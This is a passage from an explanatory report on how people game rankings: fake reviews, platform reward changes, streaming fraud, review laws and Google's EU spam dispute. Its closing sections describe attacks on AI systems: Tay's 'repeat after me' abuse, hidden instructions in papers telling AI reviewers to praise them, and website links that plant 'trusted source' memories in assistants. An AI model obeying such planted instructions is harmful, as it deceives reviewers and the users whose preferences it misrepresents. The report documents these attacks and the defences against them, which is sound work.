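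This design is partly circular. If Yelp's software is more likely to filter extreme reviews, filtered reviews will tend to be extreme whether or not they are fake. Luca and Zervas therefore also studied businesses that Yelp had caught soliciting fake reviews in a sting operation, and found similar patterns. This second sample covers only businesses that fell for the sting, but it does not depend on the filter.

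### Amazon sellers who bought reviews

Requiring a purchase makes a fake review more expensive, but many sellers are willing to pay. For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2021), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio sent research assistants into private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. On an average day in 2020 they found about 23 groups with roughly 16,000 members each, though some people belonged to several. A recruit bought the product, posted a five-star review that carried Amazon's "Verified Purchase" label, and then received a refund through PayPal. For about 15 percent of products, sellers also offered a commission, averaging $6.24. Sellers told recruits to find the product by searching for keywords, because a direct link might have alerted Amazon, and usually asked them to wait ten days before posting.

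He and colleagues calculated the cost of such a review. For a product that sells for $25 and costs $15 to make, the seller refunds the $25, covers about $2.40 in sales tax and PayPal fees, and receives $23 from Amazon after an 8 percent commission. Including the $15 cost of the product, the review costs the seller about $19.40. Each later sale to an ordinary customer earns $8, so the review pays for itself after 2.4 extra sales. If the product costs $20 to make, the review costs about $24.40, each sale earns only $3, and the seller needs 8.1 extra sales.

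At a given price, a fake review is a better investment for a seller whose product costs less to make and is probably worse. A designer wants a signal that favors better products instead. This calculation leaves out the risk of punishment. Similar reasoning may explain why fake negative reviews of competitors, which Mayzlin and colleagues inferred among hotels, are less likely on Amazon. A seller would have to buy the rival's product at full price, and any customers driven away might go to dozens of other sellers.

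Between October 2019 and June 2020 the assistants identified about 1,500 products whose sellers were recruiting reviewers. Few of the products were unknown or badly rated. The median product was five months old and had 45 reviews. The average rating was 4.4 stars, slightly higher than for competing products, though sellers may have inflated it by buying reviews earlier. Sales had typically been falling before recruitment began. Afterwards the weekly average rating rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, the number of new reviews nearly doubled, and estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20.

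Sellers also cut prices and bought more advertising at the same time, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the reviews. Amazon's mass deletion of reviews in mid-March 2020 allowed He and colleagues to make a better comparison. They used as controls 74 products whose sellers happened to start recruiting reviewers around then and gained few reviews from it. They compared these with 1,307 products whose sellers had recruited at other times. Amazon gives a lower sales rank number to a product that sells more, and the rank number of the 1,307 products fell relative to the controls. The researchers put the reduction at 45.5 percent, but the coefficient in their logarithmic model, −0.375, corresponds to about 31 percent, since $1 - e^{-0.375} \approx 0.31$.

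The direction of the effect is credible. The effect did not appear in repeat analyses that used imaginary deletion dates four weeks earlier or later, and sponsored listings, coupons and prices changed similarly in both groups. Its size is less certain, because the control group has only 74 products and the deletion coincided with the first weeks of the pandemic, when Amazon stopped accepting many non-essential goods into its warehouses. The model adjusts for shocks that affected all products equally in a given week, but not for shocks that affected the control products more.

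Sales and ratings fell after recruitment ended, and the share of one-star reviews rose by roughly 70 percent. Part of that rise is mechanical, because bought five-star reviews had been holding down the one-star share. But average ratings also fell below their level four weeks before the last recruiting post. Half of the campaigns lasted six days or less, so for many products that earlier level predated the recruiting that He and colleagues observed.

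Among products whose sellers recruited fake reviewers, those listed for under 60 days did worst. Two months after recruitment ended, more than 20 percent of their new reviews gave one star. The data do not support economists' suggestion that fake reviews could work like advertising, helping sellers of good new products attract their first customers.

Amazon eventually deleted about 43 percent of the reviews of products whose sellers had recruited fake reviewers, but the median deletion came 53 days after posting. By then most campaigns had ended and the sellers had made their extra sales. The products also kept their higher positions in Amazon's search results for at least two months. He and colleagues therefore suggested demoting a product when Amazon deletes its fake reviews, which would reduce the seller's reward even when the deletion comes late.

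### YouTube and Facebook change what they reward

A recommender can choose only from what people have made. Boutilier and colleagues at Google argue that most recommenders pick the best available item for one person at a time, without accounting for how this affects what creators will make next. Two large platforms learned about this effect on creators by changing what they rewarded.

YouTube's recommendations at first favoured videos that people were likely to click. In early 2012 users complained about "reply girls", women who posted short responses to popular videos and drew clicks with revealing thumbnails. In March YouTube began to favour watch time, so a video gained little from a viewer who clicked on a misleading thumbnail and left after five seconds. YouTube extended the change to search in October. Cristos Goodrow, an engineering executive there, later wrote that views immediately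 fell by 20 percent.

Creators adapted by making longer videos. People who filmed themselves playing video games could easily record half an hour a day, while animators, who might need weeks to make two minutes, complained that the new rule punished them. Some of the extra length was padding, which counts as gaming if it keeps people watching without giving them anything more. But YouTube also let creators place advertisements in the middle of videos that were at least ten minutes long, a threshold it lowered to eight in 2020. A video that runs ten minutes and five seconds is more likely a response to the advertising rule, since watch time has no such threshold. YouTube later added surveys that ask viewers to rate what they watched, and trained models to predict everyone else's answers.

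In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" over passive viewing. According to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal published in 2021, a like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment 30, so an argument scored as well as a friendly conversation. In 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the feed was rewarding divisive posts and that his staff felt pressure to produce bad material or fall behind. In 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that a Polish political party had gone from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80 percent negative, and that its staff attributed the shift to the change in the feed.

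These accounts are good evidence of how publishers understood the rule, but weaker evidence of how much it changed the feed as a whole. They come from a few organisations with an interest in blaming Facebook, and no one has published a comparison with a feed that kept the old rule. Facebook said its ranking had not caused the world's political divisions, but it reduced the role of predicted comments and shares in ranking political and health posts, and by late 2020 it had cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero.

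### Machine-made music with machine listeners

Most music streaming services pay rights holders from a shared pool, in proportion to their share of all streams. A fake stream therefore takes money mainly from other musicians, and a person who controls both the songs and the accounts that play them can collect royalties without an audience.

In September 2024 federal prosecutors in New York charged Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, with using automated listeners to collect streaming royalties. According to the indictment, he once calculated that he had 52 cloud computing accounts, each running 20 automated listeners that could each play about 636 songs a day. At half a cent per stream, the total of 661,440 daily streams would earn $3,307 a day, or about $1.2 million a year. He needed a large catalogue because a few songs with millions of plays would have looked suspicious, and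 from 2018 he obtained hundreds of thousands of AI-generated tracks. Prosecutors put his royalties at more than $10 million. In March 2026 he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud and agreed to forfeit about $8 million.

Since 2024, Spotify has paid royalties only on tracks with at least 1,000 streams in the previous year. This removes the profit from uploading vast numbers of songs that get a few plays each, but it would have done little to stop Smith. His daily total comes to about 241 million streams a year, enough to get 241,000 tracks past the threshold.

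The French service Deezer reported in January 2026 that it received about 60,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or 39 percent of its new uploads. It classed up to 85 percent of the streams of such tracks in 2025 as fraudulent, compared with 8 percent of streams across its whole catalogue. AI-generated music still accounted for a very small part of listening. The figures depend on Deezer's own detectors, which it sells to other companies. The figures suggest that many people upload AI-generated music mainly to collect royalties from fake streams, but fraud with human recordings may be harder to detect.

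### Laws against fake reviews

Rules on advertising and deception already covered fake reviews. In 2012 the British Advertising Standards Authority told TripAdvisor to stop claiming that its reviews were honest, real or trusted, because some of them might not be genuine. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against a seller of weight-loss supplements that had bought reviews on Amazon. But a 2021 Supreme Court decision made it harder for the FTC to recover money from companies in such cases.

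The Federal Trade Commission's rule on consumer reviews, in force since 21 October 2024, lets it seek civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. The rule forbids businesses to write, buy or sell fake reviews, including AI-generated ones, or to pay for reviews on condition that they be positive or negative. It also covers reviews by company insiders who don't disclose their connection, and buying fake followers or views to exaggerate influence for commercial purposes. In December 2025 the FTC sent ten companies warning letters about possible violations. The letters are not findings that the companies broke the rule.

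American law mainly targets businesses that produce or buy fake reviews, and a site does not violate the FTC's rule merely by hosting reviews. This leaves a gap for Amazon in particular. Sherry He and colleagues matched about 70 percent of the products they studied to sellers in US trademark records, and 84 percent of those sellers were in China, where an American regulator will struggle to collect a penalty.

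British law also requires sites that publish reviews to take reasonable and proportionate steps to keep out fake ones. This duty comes from the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose consumer provisions took effect in April 2025. The Competition and Markets Authority can itself decide that a business has broken the law and fine it up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. An investigation it began under older law in 2020 led Google in January 2025 and Amazon in June 2025 to commit formally to improving detection and punishing businesses and reviewers involved in fakes. In March 2026 the authority used its new powers to open investigations of five businesses over reviews.

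There seems to be no published estimate of how far either law has reduced fake reviews.

### What followed when X published its code

Twitter (now X) published much of its recommendation code on 31 March 2023. The system predicted the probability of various reactions to a post, multiplied each by a weight and added up the results. Unlike the leaked Google documentation, a document accompanying the code gave the weights. These were 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the post's author then engaged with. Raising the predicted chance of that last reaction by one percentage point added 0.75 to a post's score, more than the 0.5 added by a like predicted with certainty.

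Marketing advisers quickly told people to provoke replies and answer them. It is hard to tell whether many users did so because of the code, because in July 2023 X also gave popular accounts a separate reason to seek replies when it began paying them a share of the revenue from advertisements shown there. The company could also change the weights at any time without publishing the new ones.

The best evidence of manipulation concerns attacks on other people's accounts. Readers of the code noticed that blocks, mutes and reports lowered an account's standing, so a coordinated group could use them to reduce someone's reach. Within days, a public register of software vulnerabilities listed this weakness and recorded that people had exploited it in March and April 2023. The code was published on 31 March, so at least some groups had probably worked out the tactic without it. Victims could learn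 from the published code how their reach was being reduced, but other people could also learn the tactic from it.

In January 2026 X published a new version, built on a model that learns from each user's history and relies much less on hand-written rules. It again listed the reactions that count but left out the weights. Nobody appears to have measured gaming before and after either release.

### Counting removals

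Amazon says it blocked more than 250 million suspected fake reviews in 2023 and more than 275 million in 2024. Better detection would raise these totals even if the number of fake reviews stayed the same. The totals also count blocked attempts rather than people, so a program that tries and fails to post the same review from 1,000 accounts adds 1,000. They exclude fake reviews that Amazon failed to block.

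Removals also include mistakes. He and colleagues found that Amazon deleted 23 percent of the reviews of competing products whose sellers they had not seen recruiting reviewers. Some of those sellers may have bought reviews elsewhere, and some of the deleted reviews may have been honest. These explanations imply very different amounts of gaming, and it is impossible to tell them apart from the deletions alone. For the same reason, the 16 percent of reviews that Yelp filtered is not an estimate of how many were fake.

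Estimating how common fake reviews are would require a random sample of published reviews and an independent way to tell which ones were paid for. The Facebook groups showed which sellers were buying reviews, but sellers handled refunds through private messages and PayPal, so even He and colleagues could not tell which individual reviews were fake.

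## Interviews, surveys and a legal dispute over what counts as gaming

Researchers can learn little from a deleted review or a penalised page about the person behind it, who may not consider it gaming. Some have therefore interviewed people whose income depends on a ranking and watched some of them at work, while others have surveyed people who build machine learning systems. Much of the disagreement is over where legitimate effort ends. This became a legal question in November 2025, when the European Commission opened an investigation into one of Google's spam rules.

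### People who live by a ranking

Malte Ziewitz's *Rethinking Gaming* (2019) reports on ethnographic fieldwork among search engine optimization consultants. Clients pay these consultants to respond to what Google measures, but Google may penalise a client whose response is too obvious. Ziewitz found no settled line between good optimization and gaming, so the consultants had to keep working out which techniques were acceptable and justifying their judgments to others. The fieldwork is stronger evidence of how consultants argue about these limits than of how often they exceed them.

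Influencers, who earn money from their social media following, have a similar problem. In early 2016 Instagram announced that it would begin ordering each person's feed by what it believed that person would care about most. In *Critical Algorithmic Literacy*, Cotter (2020) used influencers' online discussions and interviews to study how they responded. She describes their work as a "visibility game" whose rules Instagram sets, partly in its written terms and partly through its ranking algorithm. One influencer wrote in a Facebook group that influencers were "kneeling in worship of the algorithm". They tried to learn the rules by testing their own posts, comparing notes, following the news and taking courses.

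Some influencers pursued what Cotter calls relational influence, which comes from real exchanges with followers. Others pursued simulated influence, meaning the numbers without the relationships. Some of this second group used Jarvee, a program that automatically follows other accounts in the hope that their owners will follow back. Both groups faced the same algorithm, so the algorithm alone cannot explain why only some influencers faked their signals. Cotter studied influencers who discussed the algorithm with each other, and those who never think about it may behave differently.

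For *The Invisible Cage* (2021), Hatim Rahman followed freelancers on an online labour platform for more than three years, using interviews, archival data and his own observations as a registered user. The platform had introduced a new score to distinguish more clearly between freelancers but kept the formula secret. Some freelancers experimented with ways to raise their scores, while others limited what they did on the platform. Their choice depended on how well they were already doing, how much they relied on the platform for work, and whether their score had recently fallen.

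Keeping the formula secret probably made the score harder to game, but it also kept honest freelancers from learning whether better work would raise their scores. Rahman studied one platform, so his interviews cannot show how common either response is elsewhere. Some of the freelancers he interviewed responded to the unknown rule by doing less, which a count of fake reviews or banned accounts would not capture.

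In *"Gaming the System"* (2019), Caitlin Petre, Brooke Erin Duffy and Emily Hund examined how Google, Facebook and Instagram distinguish acceptable strategies from manipulation. They concluded that the line is vague and largely follows the companies' material interests. They call the platforms' stance "platform paternalism". Cotter argues that platforms can dismiss an outsider's account of how a ranking works because they keep their algorithms secret and restrict access to user data, which leaves the outsider little means of proving it.

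### People who build the systems

Evidence about designers comes mainly from research on machine learning security, which covers stolen models and leaked data as well as gaming. In an early study, *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed staff at 28 organisations. At 25 of these, staff said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. Interviewees worried most about poisoning attacks.

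For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2023), Kathrin Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners, some of whom had encountered real attacks. The researchers found no characteristic of an organisation that predicted whether it had faced threats. Organisations that had faced threats, or expected to become a target, had more defences. This correlation could also arise because organisations with more defences notice more attacks.

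In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Grosse and colleagues compared academic research with answers from 271 practitioners. Every type of attack they considered was possible in practice, but researchers often assumed that attackers had information outsiders seldom get. Laboratory success rates may therefore overstate what an ordinary seller or applicant could achieve.

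Jaron Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and data engineers for *"Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy"* (2023) to find out why defences were so rare. The interviewees said that their employers gave them little encouragement or training, that the risk was hard to judge, and that company goals favoured other work. These explanations come from people who might otherwise be blamed for the missing defences, but they are consistent with what Kumar's group heard three years earlier.

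Figures on how many organisations have suffered attacks vary widely. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025) covered 600 organisations, all of which had suffered a data breach. Thirteen percent reported a breach of an AI model or application, and another 8 percent did not know whether they had had one. Among the 13 percent, 97 percent lacked proper access controls for their AI systems. HiddenLayer, which sells security for such systems, reported in the same year that 74 percent of the IT leaders it surveyed were sure their company had suffered an AI breach. The gap is too wide to be due to chance, and the two surveys probably counted different things.

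Neither figure measures gaming. Sellers who buy reviews and applicants who word their CVs to suit a hiring program are usually entitled to use the systems they game, so access controls would not stop them. A company may also record losses from gaming as fraud or spam and leave them out of a survey about AI security.

### The European case against Google's rule

Google's site reputation abuse policy of March 2024 led to the European investigation. The policy bans rented reputation, which the SEO trade calls "parasite SEO". At first Google exempted publishers that kept editorial oversight of their sponsored sections. It removed this exemption in November 2024, according to PPC Land's *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30* (2026). From then on, a newspaper could break the rule even if its own staff had helped produce the pages.

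Many European newspapers had a section of discount codes supplied by a commercial partner. Hello Partner's *Google's parasite SEO crackdown hits Europe's coupon giants* (2025) describes screenshots of a French search for "code lego". In December 2024, pages from Le Monde, Le Figaro and Le Nouvel Obs appeared near the top. By January 2025 these had gone, and the retailer's own site had largely replaced them. Search Engine Land's *Google sending manual actions for site reputation abuse in Europe* covered similar losses in Italy and Spain, and Germany followed about a week later. The screenshots show which sites lost their positions, but not whether shoppers found better or worse codes afterwards.

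The European Publishers Council complained to the European Commission, which enforces the Digital Markets Act. This law places special duties on "gatekeepers", the large platforms through which businesses reach customers. On 13 November 2025 the Commission opened formal proceedings against Google's parent company, Alphabet. *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments* (Pingen, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 10 percent of worldwide turnover, or 20 percent for repeated violations.

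The Commission was concerned that Google appeared to be demoting news sites for carrying commercial partners' content, which the Commission called "a common and legitimate way for publishers to monetise their websites". It did not accuse Google of being wrong about spam in general. According to JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google's anti-spam policy* (2025), the investigation concerned Article 6(5) of the Act, which requires fair and non-discriminatory ranking, and Article 6(12), which requires fair conditions of access for businesses. A Commission spokesperson told Euronews that Google might have applied its policy to news content in a "non-justified way". The Commission asked publishers for evidence of lost traffic and revenue, and aimed to finish within 12 months.

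Google replied in *Defending Search users from "Parasite SEO" spam* on the day the case opened. It called the investigation misguided and argued that the policy protected people from deceptive, low-quality content and scams. It also cited a German court that had dismissed a similar claim and found the policy valid and reasonable. That ruling supports Google's reading of the rule, but it does not bind the Commission in a case under the Digital Markets Act.

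The next day News Media Europe, a publishers' association, answered with *Defending news readers from the overreach of Google's anti-spam policy* (2025), a parody of Google's post. The association wrote that the policy existed "to protect Google's own ranking systems" and was depriving thousands of publishers of revenue that paid for independent reporting. That the revenue supports good journalism doesn't show that the coupon pages earning it are good.

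In May 2026 Google offered to change its site reputation policy. It did not publish the full terms, but The Next Web's *Google offers EU concessions on news-search ranking* (2026) reported that Google had offered to adjust how the policy applied to news sites and make its effects on them more transparent. The Commission gave interested parties about a week to comment, according to a document seen by Reuters. In July it fined Google €890 million in a separate case, for favouring its own services in search. On 28 August Google announced that, from 30 August, manual actions under the policy would no longer affect searches in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein).

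### What changed on 30 August 2026

The new treatment depends on the searcher's location, regardless of where the publisher is based. For someone searching in Paris, the penalty does not apply even to an American newspaper's coupon section. A French newspaper's penalised coupon section is still demoted for someone searching in London.

Google may now classify such a section in the EEA as separate from the rest of the site, so that its systems gradually learn to rank it independently. Publishers there therefore did not simply get their old positions back. Suppose a coupon page would rank 30th on its own merits, but the newspaper's reputation lifts it to third. A manual action might push it beyond 100th or remove it, while separation would let it drift towards 30th. The newspaper therefore gains something from losing the penalty, but perhaps not much, since few people look that far down the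 results. PPC Land compared separation to withdrawing a subsidy.

Google left the penalty unchanged outside Europe, but it also announced that it was clarifying its criteria, and its reviewers now apply the clarified criteria worldwide. News reports that described the policy outside Europe as unchanged were therefore only partly right. Reviewers consider whether the host site has contributed enough input or editorial oversight for the section to count as part of the site. For example, Google would probably leave alone a coupon page that a publisher runs with a specialist partner if the two choose the offers together, the page names the publisher as responsible, and readers can reach it from the site's menus. Google had ruled out editorial involvement as a defence in November 2024, but it is now among the main things reviewers look for.

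Google revised the policy rather than repealing it, and still reviews sites, notifies their owners and applies the penalty to searches from outside the EEA. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, nevertheless welcomed the "repeal" of the policy, according to Outlook Business' *Google Tweaks Search Spam Rules In Europe After EU Antitrust Probe*. Google repeated its concern that applying the Digital Markets Act too broadly could stop it from dealing with real threats. The Commission said it would monitor how Google applied the revised policy but did not announce an end to the proceedings.

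The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argued in *Google's Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* that weaker enforcement of the spam policy could fill European search results with poor pages on reputable sites. It offered no measurements of search results after the change, and the survey it cited dates from spring 2025, more than a year earlier. In that survey, 33 percent of Europeans reported that online search had become worse since the Digital Markets Act took effect.

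PPC Land's *EU defends big publishers spam revenue while small sites burned* reported that Lars Lofgren, a content strategist, had objected to the investigation. He complained that changes to Google's ranking had ruined independent websites, whose owners got a meeting with the company, while large publishers that exploited their reputation got the Commission's protection. The Next Web's *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* noted that the change for publishers covered only manual penalties, whereas automated systems do most of the ranking.

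### Measuring the effect

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of what the change did to search results. It offers an unusually good opportunity, because Google now treats the same page in two ways at once. *The Same Penalized Page Ranks in Paris and Vanishes in New York*, a post on a software vendor's blog, suggests comparing a penalised section's traffic from inside and outside the EEA, before and after 30 August. If $E$ is the number of daily clicks from the EEA and $N$ the number from elsewhere, the estimated effect is

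$$\frac{E_{\text{after}} / E_{\text{before}}}{N_{\text{after}} / N_{\text{before}}}$$

Suppose a section's clicks from France rise from 100 a day to 300, while its clicks from Britain rise from 100 to 150. The new policy cannot have caused the British increase. Assuming French clicks would also have risen to 150 without the policy, its estimated effect is only a doubling, from 150 to 300.

This assumes that everything else affected both regions in the same proportion. Google's August and September spam updates could have hit coupon pages harder in one language than another. Separation also complicates the estimate, since its effect may build up over months while the penalty ends at once. Publishers removed some of the pages after Google started enforcing the rule. Forbes, for example, took down its coupon directory in May 2024.

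Publishers own the traffic data and might release only the results that help their case. Even complete data would show only how much traffic they lost to the penalty. To test Google's claim that the policy protects searchers, people would have to judge the search results from both regions without knowing which region they came from.

### Is gaming only a label?

The European dispute lends some support to the view that gaming is just what powerful companies call conduct they dislike. Google wrote the rule, judged who had broken it, tightened it in 2024 and loosened it when a regulator threatened a fine. An unchanged newspaper coupon section could have violated the policy in 2025 and matched Google's example of an acceptable section in September 2026. This history fits well with Petre, Duffy and Hund's finding that the line between gaming and acceptable conduct follows the platforms' interests.

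But some fakes deceive people whether or not a platform counts them as gaming. A shopper who buys a kettle because of paid five-star reviews has been misled about what its buyers thought. That would be true even if Amazon allowed paid reviews, which British lawmakers and US regulators have banned independently of Amazon's rules. Similarly, an influencer who fills an account with automated followers misleads any advertiser who pays to reach that audience.

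Users also draw such lines themselves. Ziewitz's consultants argued about which techniques were acceptable, and some of Cotter's influencers valued authentic relationships over numbers. They may have absorbed these standards from Google and Instagram, which can punish them, but honest sellers and creators have their own reason to object to fakes, because they can lose customers to them.

The rented coupon page is a harder case. If the newspaper labels the section clearly and the codes work, its readers are not deceived, but a rival coupon site may still lose its place to a page that ranks well because of the newspaper's reporting. Whether that is unfair depends on what the newspaper contributes. Its reputation is some guide to the page's quality if it checks the codes and removes expired ones, but not if it only rents out the space. In that case, the page is gaming the ranking even if no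 reader is misled.

A platform's interests can explain which conduct it punishes, but they do not determine whether that conduct deceives anyone. Fake reviews are deceptive even if a search engine penalises them because they drive away its customers. A search engine may also forbid conduct that misleads nobody, such as a researcher's automated rank checks.

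## Incident reports on machine learning systems in use

Outsiders can sample search results and product reviews, but they seldom see what people enter into chatbots or AI assistants. Much of the public evidence on how people manipulate these systems is therefore in incident reports, each describing a single episode or campaign. These reports usually come from the company that runs the system, or from a journalist or researcher who noticed something odd.

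### Tay

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter. The company's Chinese chatbot, XiaoIce, already had about 40 million users. Tay took in whatever people tweeted at it, and Microsoft expected these conversations to improve it. Within a day, Tay was posting racist and sexist messages.

A Microsoft spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016), a student newspaper, described one method, in which people tweeted "repeat after me" at Tay and it posted the rest of their message. Users had no obvious way to make money from this, so their most likely motives were amusement and ideology, both of which are on boyd's list.

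Tay may have been an early case of poisoning, in which a chatbot learned hatred from the people who talked to it. eWeek reported that Tay began by parroting people, which a program can do without learning anything, and ended up generating offensive posts of its own, which would be closer to poisoning. In Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Peter Lee, who led the company's research division, confirmed that the attackers had exploited a specific vulnerability but did not say what it was, so it is unclear how much of the abuse Tay had learned.

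Tay was posting in public, so nobody had to investigate to discover the problem. Microsoft took Tay offline. Lee wrote that his team had stress-tested Tay and prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one, and that they were working on the vulnerability. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter on 30 March while testing it, and it posted about drugs. These posts are weak evidence about whether the repair worked, since Microsoft had not announced that the repair was finished and the posts may have had a different cause.

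### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

Academic journals and conferences ask researchers to review each other's papers before accepting them. Some reviewers now have a language model write the review, often against the rules. The model reads all the text in the paper's file, including white or microscopic text that a person would not notice. An author can therefore hide instructions to the model in the paper, much as website owners hid keywords in their pages in the 1990s. Language models do not reliably distinguish the document they are processing from instructions about what to do with it. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection because the instructions come from the document, not the person using the model.

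In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 17 papers on arXiv, a public repository where researchers post papers before peer review. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) searched for typical phrases and found 18 such papers. Ten contained instructions to write a positive review, three contained instructions to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three dictated an outline of the review, including which strengths to praise, and allowed only trivial weaknesses, such as the formatting of figures.

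One author defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. Lin points out that a real trap would not need to benefit the author. It could, for example, ask the model to review a different paper, but all 18 papers asked for favourable treatment. The wording was often identical, which suggests that authors copied it from each other. A post on a statistics blog, *Hey, Neurips and ICML. Time to do some scraping of your submissions*, traces the idea to a tweet from November 2024 and a research paper from the following month, both written to expose the possibility.

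No one has shown that hidden instructions got any of these 18 papers a better review. When Lin asked a model for criticism, the instructions did not change its answer. They may matter more when a reviewer simply asks for a review.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) learned of the problem after it had chosen its papers for 2025. It found a handful of accepted papers with hidden instructions but did not reject them, because the conference was about a week away and the authors had probably booked travel. It contacted the authors and reported them to its oversight committee and board. In a statement added to ICML's *Publication Ethics* on 11 July, the organisers called the practice scientific misconduct, even though ICML had forbidden its reviewers to use language models. They compared it to offering a bribe, which is wrong even if the reviewer is not supposed to take it.

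ICML made the penalty much harsher the next year. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues warned in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that prompt injection in one paper could lead to the rejection of every paper by any of its authors, including co-authors who knew nothing about it. Under its *Peer-review Ethics*, ICML also collects the names of people who break its rules and may share them with other conferences and journals. ICML does not appear to have published a count of hidden instructions in its 2026 submissions, so it is hard to tell whether the threat worked.

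Conferences can also screen papers for hidden text. Lin describes a test that compares the text stored in a file with the text that software recognises in an image of the page. Text found only in the file is invisible to a human reader. Search engines can use a similar comparison to detect cloaking.

### ICML uses hidden text to catch reviewers

Reviewers have their own reason to cheat. ICML 2026 required a nominated reviewer for every submitted paper, so some people were reviewing mainly to get their own work considered. A conference treats a written review as evidence that a qualified person has read and judged the paper. A reviewer who submits a language model's output fakes that evidence with very little effort.

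ICML offered reviewers two policies. Policy A banned language models, while Policy B allowed them for understanding the paper and polishing the review. Nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had to review under Policy A. The organisers then hid an instruction in every submitted paper for language models to include two particular phrases in the review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, 2026). They drew the phrases at random for each paper from a dictionary of 170,000.

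The random choice protects honest reviewers. The dictionary contains about 14.4 billion possible pairs of phrases:

$$\binom{170{,}000}{2} \approx 1.44 \times 10^{10}$$

If a reviewer working alone uses ten phrases from the dictionary, they form 45 pairs. The chance that one of those pairs is the one hidden in the paper under review is 45 in 14.4 billion, or about one in 320 million. This holds even if the reviewer favours stock phrases, because the organisers chose the pair without regard to how anyone writes. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review at 0.0001. A person also checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had only mentioned finding the hidden text.

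The organisers flagged 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use language models. They deleted these reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used a model for more than half of theirs. They also rejected 497 papers, about 2 percent of all submissions, because the reviewers nominated for those papers were among the 506.

Reviewers could easily have avoided the trap by rewording the model's output or removing the hidden text. The trap was publicly known for almost the whole review period, yet it still caught hundreds of people. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledged that it might catch only the most careless reviewers, who gave the whole file to a model and pasted in the answer.

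NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, hid instructions in papers to catch AI-written reviews in 2026, which made hidden text a less reliable sign that an author was cheating. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer found the text when he converted a paper to a Word document. He assumed that the authors had planted it and recommended rejection, then withdrew his objection after finding hidden text in a second paper. The organisers told reviewers who contacted them not to penalise the papers, but some reviewers may have penalised them without asking.

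Auer also objected that treating reviewers as suspects damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, told The Transmitter that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" for it. ICML's reviewers had chosen or accepted a ban on language models, so those caught have a weaker case that the rule was unfair.

### Links that change an assistant's memory

Many AI assistants can store facts about their users, such as a preference for short answers, and apply them in later conversations. Many also accept links that open the assistant with a question already filled in. A company can exploit both features with a "Summarize with AI" button on its website. The button opens the visitor's assistant and asks for a summary of the page, but the request also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The assistant treats this as the visitor's own preference,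 even though the company wrote it and the visitor may never have heard of the company before.

Microsoft (2026) called this "AI Recommendation Poisoning". Its researchers found it while studying other forms of prompt injection, according to the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026). Over 60 days, they examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and law. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Some prompts only asked the assistant to cite the company in future, while the most aggressive inserted whole passages of advertising copy.

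The companies needed little skill. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools, including a software package called CiteMET. Promoters advertised such tools as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs". Adding the button to a website could be as easy as installing a plugin. This is far cheaper than buying reviews, each of which cost Amazon sellers the price of a product, but the button affects only people who click it.

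Microsoft said it had added several protections to Copilot, its assistant. The company blocks known patterns of prompt injection, tries to separate users' instructions from outside material, and lets users view and delete stored memories. In several cases, its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. They also said that how well the technique worked varied between assistants and had changed over time. This suggests that some repairs worked, but a company using the technique can reword its prompt, and Microsoft did not publish success rates for Copilot or its competitors.

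There is strong evidence that companies used buttons with links to try to influence assistants' memories, but much weaker evidence that this changed what anyone bought. Microsoft illustrated the danger with a fictitious example in which a finance chief commits millions to a cloud provider after clicking such a button. It did not report how many people clicked the links or identify a real recommendation that changed because of one. The count of 31 companies is a minimum, since the researchers would have missed buttons whose links never appeared in the emails they examined.

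### Fake accounts used to copy Claude

Some people try to word their requests so that a language model will do things its developer trained it to refuse. Others seek enormous numbers of ordinary answers for distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely distill their own models, but a competitor can use the technique to acquire abilities that would cost much more to develop independently.

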